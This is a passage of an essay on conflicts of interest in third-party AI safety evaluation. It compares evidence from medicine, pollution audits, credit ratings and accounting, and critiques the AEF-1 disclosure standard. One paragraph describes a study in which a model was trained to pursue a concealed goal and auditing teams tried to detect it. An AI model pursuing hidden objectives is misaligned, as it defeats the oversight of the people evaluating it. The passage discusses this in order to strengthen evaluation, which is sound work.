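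Researchers can also set a higher standard of proof for bad news. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of research on Facebook. When Meta, Facebook's parent company, studied benefits to well-being, it accepted results with up to a 10% chance of arising by luck if there was no real effect. Research by Meta and academics on the 2020 American election started with the usual 5% limit, then tightened it because the team was testing many outcomes at once. In one result, people who left Facebook voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. Its adjusted figure of 7.6% missed the tightened limit but would have passed the 10% limit used for well-being. Tightening the limit was good practice, but being strict only about possible harms biases the findings.

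When Oostrom added unpublished trials to her data, most of the sponsorship effect disappeared, because companies had mainly been publishing the trials in which their drug did well. The effect has been smaller since 2005, when leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that weren't registered in advance.

For AI this may be the most serious problem, because a lab can often decide whether anyone hears of an evaluation. Suppose Halden's model is dangerous, but a small, quick test has a 30% chance of missing the danger. If Halden commissions five such tests, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one looks reassuring. Halden can then publish only that one, which misleads the public even though every evaluator was honest. If a public register listed each outside evaluation and the model version before work began, people could see that the other four existed. The register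 would cost very little and would work regardless of who paid for the evaluations.

**Favourable wording.** In the Cochrane review, the conclusions of company-sponsored medical studies agreed with their results 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. The statin studies had the same mismatch. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers.

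AI evaluators have unusual freedom in how they describe results because few agreed thresholds exist. If a model gets through six of the ten steps needed to make a toxin, one evaluator may truthfully write that it can't provide a complete method, and another that it is more than halfway to one. Governments and journalists mostly read the summary, so an evaluator should at least decide in advance what result would count as alarming.

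**Funding those who already agree.** In what philosophers of science call industrial selection, a company funds scientists whose methods or views already suit it and does not interfere with their work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Manufacturers funded scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent because of that funding.

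AI labs can change the overall findings by choosing which evaluators to hire, even if every evaluator is honest. For example, five of ten evaluators might use demanding tests and raise an alarm about 60% of models, while the other five use gentler tests and raise one about 20%. If customers chose among the ten at random, 40% of reports would be alarming. If the labs hired only the gentler five, the figure would fall to 20% without any evaluator changing its methods or views. Editorial freedom would not prevent this, nor does it stop donors from shaping the field by choosing whom to support.

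### The evidence from AI and technology research

No study has yet shown that funding changes the findings of AI safety research. Existing studies measure how common industry money is, which subjects it is associated with, or how much attention the funded work gets.

The best-known study is by Abdalla and Abdalla, who looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Of the 33 who had also published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had received such funding. That number rose to 32 when Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and student funding.

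Those percentages exclude the 118 of 267 professors whose funding was unknown. The study also covered elite universities, where industry money is concentrated, and counted any grant at any point in a career. It did not compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded. The paper's main comparison is with tobacco, but it calls this imperfect because lawsuits exposed the cigarette companies' intentions and nothing similar has happened to technology firms. It therefore makes no claim that technology firms meant to influence anyone.

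*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. Other researchers cited these papers more often than papers without industry funding. This could be because the work was better, the companies had more computing power, or their names attract readers.

Joe Bak-Coleman, the critic of evaluators funded by AI wealth, has gone furthest in looking for an effect on content. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support.

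The team then sorted the papers into five subjects. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. We would expect this pattern if companies preferred to study their users' mistakes rather than their own designs. But the paper can't establish whether the money changed what scientists studied or went to scientists who already studied those subjects. The team also left for later the question of whether funded and unfunded papers on the same subject reach different results.

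The difference in subjects looks smaller in AI safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classifies 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies concentrated increasingly on aligning and testing models before release, and had largely left research on bias to the universities. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters that arise once people use a model, such as persuasion, medical advice or made-up answers. Company money can't be the main reason for a gap that academics share, although both groups may lack the data, which the companies hold. The Omidyar Network, an Anthropic shareholder, helped fund the study, which did not flatter Anthropic.

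The closest thing to a direct comparison of AI results by funder comes from medicine. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pooled tests of software that looks for broken bones in medical images. The software found 94% of fractures in four company-funded studies, against 89% in 11 other studies, but it correctly identified only 86% of unbroken bones, against 90%. These differences point in opposite directions, and with so few studies, both could be due to chance. Independent tests are also scarce in some areas. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 38% of 131 studies of software that analyses eye images were done without manufacturers' involvement.

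The lack of evidence in AI safety is not very reassuring, because the field is too small to reveal an effect of ordinary size. Researchers would need about 200 sponsored and 200 unsponsored evaluations to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in favourable findings from 50% to 63.5%, the difference in the drug example. In the count of 75 system cards, there were only about 166 evaluations by outsiders, regardless of who paid for them.

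Oostrom's method would need fewer. Two evaluators, one paid by the developer and the other by a foundation or government, would register their plans and then test the same version of a model for the same danger. The assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic made of each other's models are a rough start, since each company had an interest in finding faults in its rival's model, as Wyeth did with Eli Lilly's drug. Researchers could check whether each lab had found the faults in its own model that its rival reported.

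### The defence of sponsored work

Companies can pay for better research than anyone else. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that the experts interviewed doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, but it also stresses companies' access to skilled researchers and to data on how people use AI at scale. The people who build a system also know how to get the most out of it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of AI tools for fungal infections of the skin, warns that tests run by developers overstate how well ordinary doctors will do with the same tool. But when the question is whether a model could help a terrorist, an evaluator wants to find the most the model can do. An outsider with ordinary access and little help from the lab may not know how to bring out a dangerous ability, and so report that the model is safe.

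This is a good argument for giving evaluators the lab's money, tools and technical advice, but a weaker one for trusting the result, because the lab's engineers have to want the evaluator to succeed. But often the alternative to a sponsored evaluation is no evaluation, and a biased test that finds some dangers is better than none, as long as nobody takes it as proof that the system is safe.

Sponsors tend to back drugs that are likely to succeed, and something similar is probably true of AI. A lab that expects its model to fail a test may postpone the test and fix the model first, as it should, so some favourable reports will reflect safer models. But sponsored psychiatric trials still had more favourable results when the drugs were the same, so sponsors picking better drugs can't be the whole explanation there, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI labs to be different.

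Finally, defenders point out that a correlation doesn't prove corruption, and the critics agree. Abdalla and Abdalla think the vast majority of academics are honest, and industrial selection works best on people who believe what they publish. An evaluator accused of bias can fairly demand evidence about its own work. But a minister deciding whether to allow a model's release needs to know whether the reports she receives are a fair sample, and they may not be even if every author is honest.

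The medical evidence justifies giving less weight to reassuring reports that a lab paid for, but not ignoring them. An alarming report from the same evaluator deserves more weight than usual, since it goes against the sponsor's interest. Reassuring reports should probably get even less weight when their findings depend heavily on judgment. Drug trials follow a fixed plan and count outcomes, and their ratio was 1.27. The ratio was about 7 for the passive smoking articles, which assessed other people's research, although tobacco companies' habit of seeking out friendly scientists must explain some of that. Counting how many hacking tasks a model completed is similar to running a drug trial. Judging whether a lab's whole case for safety is convincing is more like writing the smoking reviews, and METR and the new embedded evaluators increasingly do this kind of work.

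## Does it matter more who pays or who chooses the evaluator?

A lab that hires an evaluator both pays it and chooses it, so studies of sponsored research can't separate the effects of the two. The law could give these roles to different parties. A regulator could pick Halden's evaluator and bill Halden, or a common fund could pay an evaluator that Halden picked. To see which change would do more good, it helps to work out what an evaluator loses by writing an honest but harsh report.

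### When softening a report pays

Suppose an evaluator finds that Halden's model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and it could describe the finding in milder terms. It gains financially from doing so when

F × d > q × L

Here F is the value of the future work the evaluator could get from Halden, and d is how much a harsh report would lower its chance of getting that work. q is the chance that someone catches the evaluator softening the report, and L is what it would lose if caught.

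Suppose the future work is worth $10 million, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 40%, so d is 0.5. One softened report in ten is discovered, which costs the evaluator $30 million in penalties and lost clients. Softening the report then adds $5 million in expected future work, against an expected loss of $3 million. If a lottery assigns the evaluators instead, Halden can't refuse renewal, so d is zero. The evaluator then gains nothing by softening the report and still faces the $3 million expected loss.

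| Arrangement | Gain from softening (F × d) | Expected loss (q × L) | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden chooses and pays | $5 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Halden chooses, a common fund pays | $5 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Halden chooses and pays, and inspectors catch one softened report in five | $5 million | $6 million | No |
| A lottery chooses, Halden pays a fixed fee | $0 | $3 million | No |

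The formula has no term for who pays. Payment matters only if the payer can also give or withhold later work. Moving the money into a fund therefore changes nothing while Halden still picks who receives it. Likewise, if a donor such as a foundation would drop an evaluator for publishing reassuring reports, the evaluator gains by exaggerating risks.

A lottery doesn't always reduce d to zero. An evaluator that also sells Halden's products, as Accenture sells Anthropic's, can still lose that business. If the lottery covers only Halden, an evaluator may also be lenient with Halden to look agreeable to rivals that still choose their own evaluators.

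The model also treats bias as calculated, though much of it is probably unconscious. Max Bazerman and two colleagues argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. But a large experiment in India suggests that changing the incentives can still make a meaningful difference, which would be unlikely if bias were entirely beyond auditors' control.

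### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and report to the plant and the state's pollution board. The plants chose and paid their auditors, but auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could ban a firm for false reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements. Taking all of them at a typical textile plant cost about $800, but plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, and both plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300.

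Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the pollution board. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A random draw moved 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
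2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

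Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' figures with independent measurements in both groups.

| Measure | Plant chose and paid | Lottery chose, pool paid |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
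| Soot and dust readings just under the limit on re-checking | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the re-checks showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the four researchers' own research centre, puts the fall at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the board punished violations, because the worst polluters had the most reason to fear an honest audit. The board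 seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants assigned to them by lottery than at plants that had hired them. A stricter comparison of each firm's readings with the re-checks points the same way, but the sample is too small to be sure. The new system therefore probably worked by getting more honest reports from the same firms, rather than by attracting more honest people. This is encouraging for AI, where nobody could replace the existing evaluators.

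The experiment doesn't show whether choosing the auditor or paying it mattered more. Polluters in the comparison group did both. The new system took away both powers at once, and it also raised the fee, added re-checks and later rewarded accuracy. Duflo and colleagues say they had too few plants to test each part separately, but they have weaker evidence on two of them. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy pay began. Audit firms also became more accurate at old-system plants after the engineers had re-checked one of their clients.

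The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors were paid from a central pool but not assigned, plants could still shop for a lenient one. If auditors were assigned but their work wasn't re-checked, there would still be room for bribes. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor might still invent the readings.

In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors, with software making the draw so that neither officials nor auditors could influence it. According to J-PAL, the plants now pay a fixed cost for their audits, which means they still fund the audits but no longer choose the auditor. J-PAL gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since then, so we don't know whether this version works as well as the trial did.

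India's national government has since extended the idea, issuing rules for environmental auditors on 29 August 2025. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises gaps in the rules' transparency and in who holds authority. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules assign projects to auditors at random and bar auditors from projects to which they have personal, financial or professional links. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs pooled fees, because auditors become lenient when their income depends on satisfying the client. Random assignment already removes most of that dependence, since a satisfied client can't hire the auditor again. A client could still haggle over the fee or pay late, but a fixed fee paid in advance would deal with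 both problems more simply than a pool.

### What happened when Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Bond ratings grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for them, but in 1970 the rating firm Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. In the four years between, both firms rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

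*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

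This evidence looks the most like a pure effect of payment, but an issuer that pays for one rating can also refuse to pay for the next. The researchers attribute the rise to the bargaining power that issuers gained. In the model's terms, S&P had given its issuers a d they hadn't had before, and its ratings rose most where F was large.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, a 2014 study of the same switches, gives a more favourable explanation. It found that after the raters began charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and came sooner, relative to those of raters that investors paid. Their more optimistic ratings also tended to go to companies that later earned higher profits. The higher ratings could have been better ones, because an issuer may share more private information with a rater it hires. Both explanations may be right, since a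 rater that learns more about all its clients can still be kinder to the most valuable. But the study suggests a drawback to taking the choice away from AI labs. A lab may tell an evaluator it hired things that it would keep from one it was forced to accept, so any system that assigns evaluators must give them a legal right to the same information.

Thirty years later, the raters' failures were much larger. More than 90% of the top AAA ratings on securities built from risky American mortgages made in 2006 and 2007 later fell to junk, according to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest in the Credit Ratings Industry* (Aguilar, 2013), remarks by a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Banks that disliked a rating could take the security to another firm, which is called ratings shopping. *Credit Rating Agencies* (Franken, 2013), a speech to the US Senate, quoted an S&P official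 who wanted to discuss changing the rating criteria "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". The raters' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the conflict of interest doesn't explain every bad rating. But a few large banks brought in much of the work, and losing one would have hurt a rater far more than losing an ordinary corporate issuer. AI evaluators are in a similar position with the labs.

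Having investors pay for credit ratings again would not make the raters neutral. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises preliminary evidence that investor-paid raters favour their clients' investment positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a skewed rating.

### Why no board assigns the raters

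In May 2010 the Senate voted to take the choice of rater away from the banks. The proposal, by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker, covered structured products, such as the mortgage securities that had failed. A new board under the SEC would pick the firm that gave each product its first rating. The board would judge firms by their capacity and expertise and later by their record of accuracy. Most of its members would be investors, such as pension fund managers, who lose money when ratings are wrong.

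The proposal passed the Senate with 11 Republican votes, but negotiations with the House of Representatives replaced it with a two-year study, the Star Tribune reported. The final law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, also required the SEC to set up a system of assignment after the study, using the Senate's version unless it found a better one. But the law let the SEC act as it judged "necessary or appropriate", so the SEC could avoid setting one up.

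In December 2012, the SEC's staff recommended more research instead of choosing a system, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). One of their doubts was that the board would control only the first rating, so a bank that disliked it could still buy a second from a friendlier firm and show investors both. The staff also worried that some raters might decline to take part. The SEC held a public discussion in May 2013, and the agenda, which Mondo Visione published, included a question about what conflicts of interest the board itself would have. The SEC has never set up the board.

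The raters opposed the proposal throughout. Franken said S&P's representative told the SEC that government assignment could slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital. S&P's parent company, McGraw-Hill, spent more than $3 million on lobbying in 2009 and 2010, the magazine Financial Advisor reported, though not all of it on this proposal. SFA, an industry group, was still opposing assignment when its *Nationally Recognized Credit Rating Organizations (NRSROs) Play Vital Role in Securitization* (2021) warned that the quality of service would fall and that a "quasi-government board" would end up setting companies' borrowing costs. The second warning is exaggerated, because the board would only have chosen who issued the rating.

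Parsont's *NRSRO Nullification* discusses the risk that the three largest credit rating agencies would give up their official registration, since the stricter rules applied only to registered firms. AI evaluators could leave a public register too if private work for the labs paid better. A regulator can prevent this by accepting reports only from registered evaluators, and only from the one it assigned. The second condition also addresses the SEC staff's worry about friendlier second opinions. Halden could still publish one, but it would have no legal effect.

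The SEC tried a gentler remedy by making issuers share their data with raters they hadn't hired. It hoped that unpaid ratings would keep the paid raters honest. By the time of the SEC's report, the programme had produced one or two ratings. Few firms will do unpaid work that might annoy a future client. Giving more AI evaluators access to a model would probably achieve equally little if the labs still decided which of them to hire.

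### Fees, consulting and rotation in financial audit

Decades of research on company-paid auditors have produced mixed results on whether fees bias their judgment. A common test is whether auditors warn that a struggling client may not survive, because they can lose the client by doing so. Reynolds and Francis (2001) looked at local offices of the five largest American accounting firms and found no sign that they favoured clients who supplied a large share of an office's fees. If anything, the auditors were tougher on those clients. Blay and Geiger (2013) found that struggling companies were less likely to receive a warning if they went on to pay the same auditor higher fees. The auditors seem to have been protecting future income, although fees may also be lower after a warning because the company shrinks and needs less auditing.

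Research on consulting fees is divided in the same way. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditors were more likely to only just meet analysts' profit forecasts, a sign that managers had adjusted the figures. In the same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between consulting fees and auditors' warnings to distressed companies. The results may differ because the two teams measured different things. An auditor risks little by letting a client adjust its profits slightly, but failing to warn investors before a bankruptcy leads to lawsuits. If so, money influences the small judgments that no one is likely to check, and an AI safety report contains many of those.

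Compulsory rotation limits how much future work an auditor can hope for. Three former chairmen of the SEC spoke in favour of making American companies change audit firms, but Congress required only the partners in charge to change. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied a similar rule in China and found that auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. A departing partner has less to gain from pleasing the client, and also knows that a colleague will soon go through the files. Italy requires companies to change the whole firm after nine years, with worse results. New auditors need time to learn a company's business, and Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that they spent more hours on the work, but that the quality of the accounts was lower in their first three years than later.

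In all six studies, the company or the accounting firm it had hired decided who did the audit. The studies therefore measure how strong the temptation is, but can't show what happens when someone else chooses. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which the audited company didn't hire its own auditor. South Korea was at least a partial exception. Since around 1990, its regulator has assigned auditors to some companies with warning signs in their accounts, and the companies still pay. Kim and Yi (2009) found that companies with assigned auditors adjusted their reported profits less than companies that chose their own. This is the closest existing test of having someone else choose the auditor while the company pays, but it is imperfect because a company that knows the regulator is watching may behave better whoever audits it.

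South Korea later extended assignment to most listed companies. After choosing their own auditors for six years, these companies must accept the regulator's choice for the next three. Many have complained that assigned auditors charge too much, which is unsurprising because they can't switch. Gujarat avoided this problem by fixing the fee.

### What transfers to AI

The evidence suggests that who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays. In Gujarat and South Korea, audited companies still paid for audits after someone else began choosing the auditor, while the change in who paid S&P seems to have raised ratings largely by giving issuers bargaining power. But AI evaluation differs from measuring smoke in ways that make it harder to run a system for assigning evaluators.

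Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and more of them wanted to take part than it could use. AI has too few interchangeable evaluators for a lottery, so a public body would have to choose by judgment. That still sets d to zero for the lab, as long as the lab has no say in the choice. But the evaluator will then want to please the public body. If that body likes alarming reports, or wants an early release for a favoured company, the evaluator's findings will be biased towards those preferences instead. Gujarat guarded against this by paying auditors for accuracy, but that requires a way to check their findings.

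AI has no reliable way to check an evaluator's report yet. In Gujarat, engineers could measure the same pollutants at the same outlet about ten days after the auditor. Two competent AI evaluators can test the same model and disagree even if both report honestly, so it is hard to prove that one softened its report. If the chance of getting caught were 2% instead of 10%, an evaluator that stood to gain $5 million from softening a report would have to risk losing more than $250 million to be deterred. Few specialist evaluators have that much to lose. METR was seeking $15 million for a year's work. Accenture could lose $250 million, but its business with the labs is worth far more than $5 million, so the loss needed to deter it would be larger too. When checking is this weak, larger fines can't make up for letting the lab choose its evaluator.

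An evaluator's work can be partly checked. A second team could rerun a sample of the recorded tests on the same version of the model, which would expose invented or selective results but not a generous interpretation. Evaluators could also be tested on models with planted faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's inner workings or training data. That exercise tested the teams' skill, but if a public body secretly included such models among the real ones, it could also learn which evaluators report what they find.

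Deep access is the other obstacle, because a lab may need months to clear an evaluator's staff and connect them to its systems. Four months of setup would take up a third of a one-year assignment but only a ninth of a three-year one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have much to learn about a client, and the Italian results support that suggestion. A non-renewable three-year term would give embedded evaluators time to learn the lab's systems without letting them hope for another contract. The lab could still reward a friendly team with better access during the term, or its staff with jobs afterwards.

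A proper test of whether payment or choice matters more would need four groups, covering each combination of who chooses the evaluator (the company or a regulator) and who pays (the company or a pooled fund). There are too few frontier labs to fill four groups. India's new audit rules cover many more projects and already assign auditors at random. A state that paid half of its auditors from a pooled fund could at least test whether the source of payment matters when the company doesn't choose the auditor.

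## Do disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules work?

A public body that picked evaluators for the labs would need to know which evaluators had ties to which lab. No such body exists yet, so the public mostly relies on evaluators to declare their own ties. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce, published AEF-1, a standard for doing this. It sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, covering the evaluator's independence, access and openness.

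### What AEF-1 requires

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, an essay of 3 December, examines the parts of AEF-1 that deal with money and ties. The main clauses are these:

| Clause | Subject | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Control | The company that provides the AI system did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator |
| 2.3 | Conflict policy | The evaluator publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and follows it |
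| 2.4 | Disclosure | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation |
| 2.4, item 3 | Equity | The disclosure includes any stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator |
| 2.4, item 5 | Simultaneous employment | The evaluator states whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor |

AEF-1 also has a checklist of such questions, and METR publishes its answers with its reports.

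An evaluator that a lab controls fails clause 2.2, but one with a conflict of interest can satisfy clause 2.4 by disclosing the conflict to readers. In practice, the standard's strictness depends on the policy each evaluator writes for itself under clause 2.3. Transluce's policy requires staff with a significant financial interest in a lab to step aside. METR commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. Another evaluator could publish and follow a much weaker policy and still meet the standard.

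Clause 2.2 is also narrower than it looks, because it covers only control that the company exercised. If Halden owned half of its evaluator but never gave it an instruction, Halden could argue that it had not exercised control, even though the evaluator's staff would know that Halden could replace their boss. The clause would be stronger if it covered the power to control an evaluator, whether or not the company used that power.

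The Forum's September letter on embedded evaluators names three early adopters: METR, Transluce and SecureBio. All three helped write the standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among the standard's authors. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce also founded the Forum and chairs it. Adoption by a large contractor such as Accenture would be a harder test. None of the clauses above would clearly stop Accenture from evaluating Anthropic, as long as it disclosed their joint business. The Forum's letter, written nine months later, would rule that business out, so the Forum's members seem to have concluded that disclosure isn't always enough.

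### Past jobs and job offers

Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long but leaves out the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. Nearly all of its 39 references concern AI, and about a third are to its authors' own work. By comparison, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' policy is about a page long.

His clearest example is the employment question. It covers only people who work for a lab while evaluating it, so someone who left last month can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals ask about the past as well. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The medical editors' standard disclosure form goes back 36 months.

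Bak-Coleman names two researchers whose earlier work for OpenAI would fall within such a period. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and contributed to METR's May 2026 report on risks at several labs, including OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his old job. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that its models could persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model.

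Neither man hid the connection, which Bak-Coleman found on their own websites. A past job can bias someone in either direction. A former employee may still own shares or have friends at the lab, or may have left in disgust. Readers should know about the job, and disclosing it takes only a line of text. Excluding everyone who had worked at a lab in the past four years would do far more harm, because it would shut out the people who know best how the labs build and test their models.

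A possible future job is more worrying, because the lab can still decide whether to offer it. Bak-Coleman's example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and appeared two weeks before Anthropic went public. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist had no question about such talks, and the answer to its question about simultaneous employment was, accurately, "No". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures as his source, so METR did tell readers about the talks.

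METR deserves credit for this disclosure, but readers could do little with it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the report, and METR states that the redactions removed more than half of the evidence it had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to trust the evaluators' judgment of evidence that only the evaluators and the company could see, which is when an evaluator's hope of a job at the company matters most.

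The American accounting profession's code of conduct requires more than disclosure. An auditor who is considering a job with a client must report it promptly and leave the audit until the talks are over. METR could have applied the same rule to one evaluator and still carried out the assessment.

### Rivals, relatives and donors

Clause 2.2 bars control by the company that provides the system, but not by a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic could each control the evaluator that assesses the other without breaking the clause. Both might prefer mild reports to overly harsh ones, because each could retaliate for a bad report.

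Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) lists Goodfire as one of four organisations that will work inside OpenAI, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it.

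The Goodfire case is weaker evidence of a gap in clause 2.2 than it first appears. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small stake in a start-up usually doesn't bring control, so extending the clause to competitors would probably not cover this arrangement. It would also miss indirect ties, such as the one through Menlo Ventures, the investment firm that led the same funding round and is a large investor in Anthropic.

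The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a better rule for such cases. When they write joint guidelines on treating heart disease, they count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. The member may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. The chair and at least half of the panel must have no relevant ties. OpenAI could do something similar by letting Goodfire, which is part-owned by OpenAI's main rival, contribute its technical findings while the other assessors judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate.

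AEF-1 refers to direct equity held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Bak-Coleman uses a hypothetical brother and sister to show what this leaves out. The brother gives his sister his shares in the AI company they founded, then leaves and starts an evaluator. While he is assessing the company, she offers him a well-paid job. An investor in the company also funds the evaluator through a charity. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of these conflicts. A question about a spouse's shares would also miss a spouse's position, such as Paul Christiano's seat on the board of OpenAI's foundation, which led to objections to METR's investigation.

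The example also covers his last two complaints. AEF-1 doesn't address an evaluator's fear that a company won't invite it back, and it doesn't require the evaluator to disclose its donors' stakes in AI companies. The second gap is easier to fix. An evaluator can ask any donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of its budget whether they own shares in a frontier lab, and publish the answer. Disclosing the fear of losing access wouldn't help readers decide which evaluators to trust, because every evaluator that needs a lab's cooperation has that fear.

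Bak-Coleman wrote his second essay because people involved with the Forum had answered his first by pointing him to AEF-1. A reasonable defence of the standard is that it sets minimum conditions, and that the general duty in clause 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts is much broader than the individual questions. An honest evaluator would read that duty as covering a job offer, as METR apparently did. But a checklist is most useful with evaluators who are careless or hope to hide something, and they will answer only the questions it contains. Adding questions about the past four years, current job talks, close relatives and major donors would take half a page.

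Some labs' rules are already stricter in places than the Forum's standard for evaluators, which is awkward for the Forum because these are the companies being assessed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include cooling-off periods as well as conflict disclosures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the agreement between evaluator and developer cover conflicts of interest. A published standard is harder to relax quietly than a lab's rules or a contract, because a lab can waive its own rules when it likes and the parties to a contract can agree to change it.

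### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-known disclosure failure in AI evaluation involved FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI released in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

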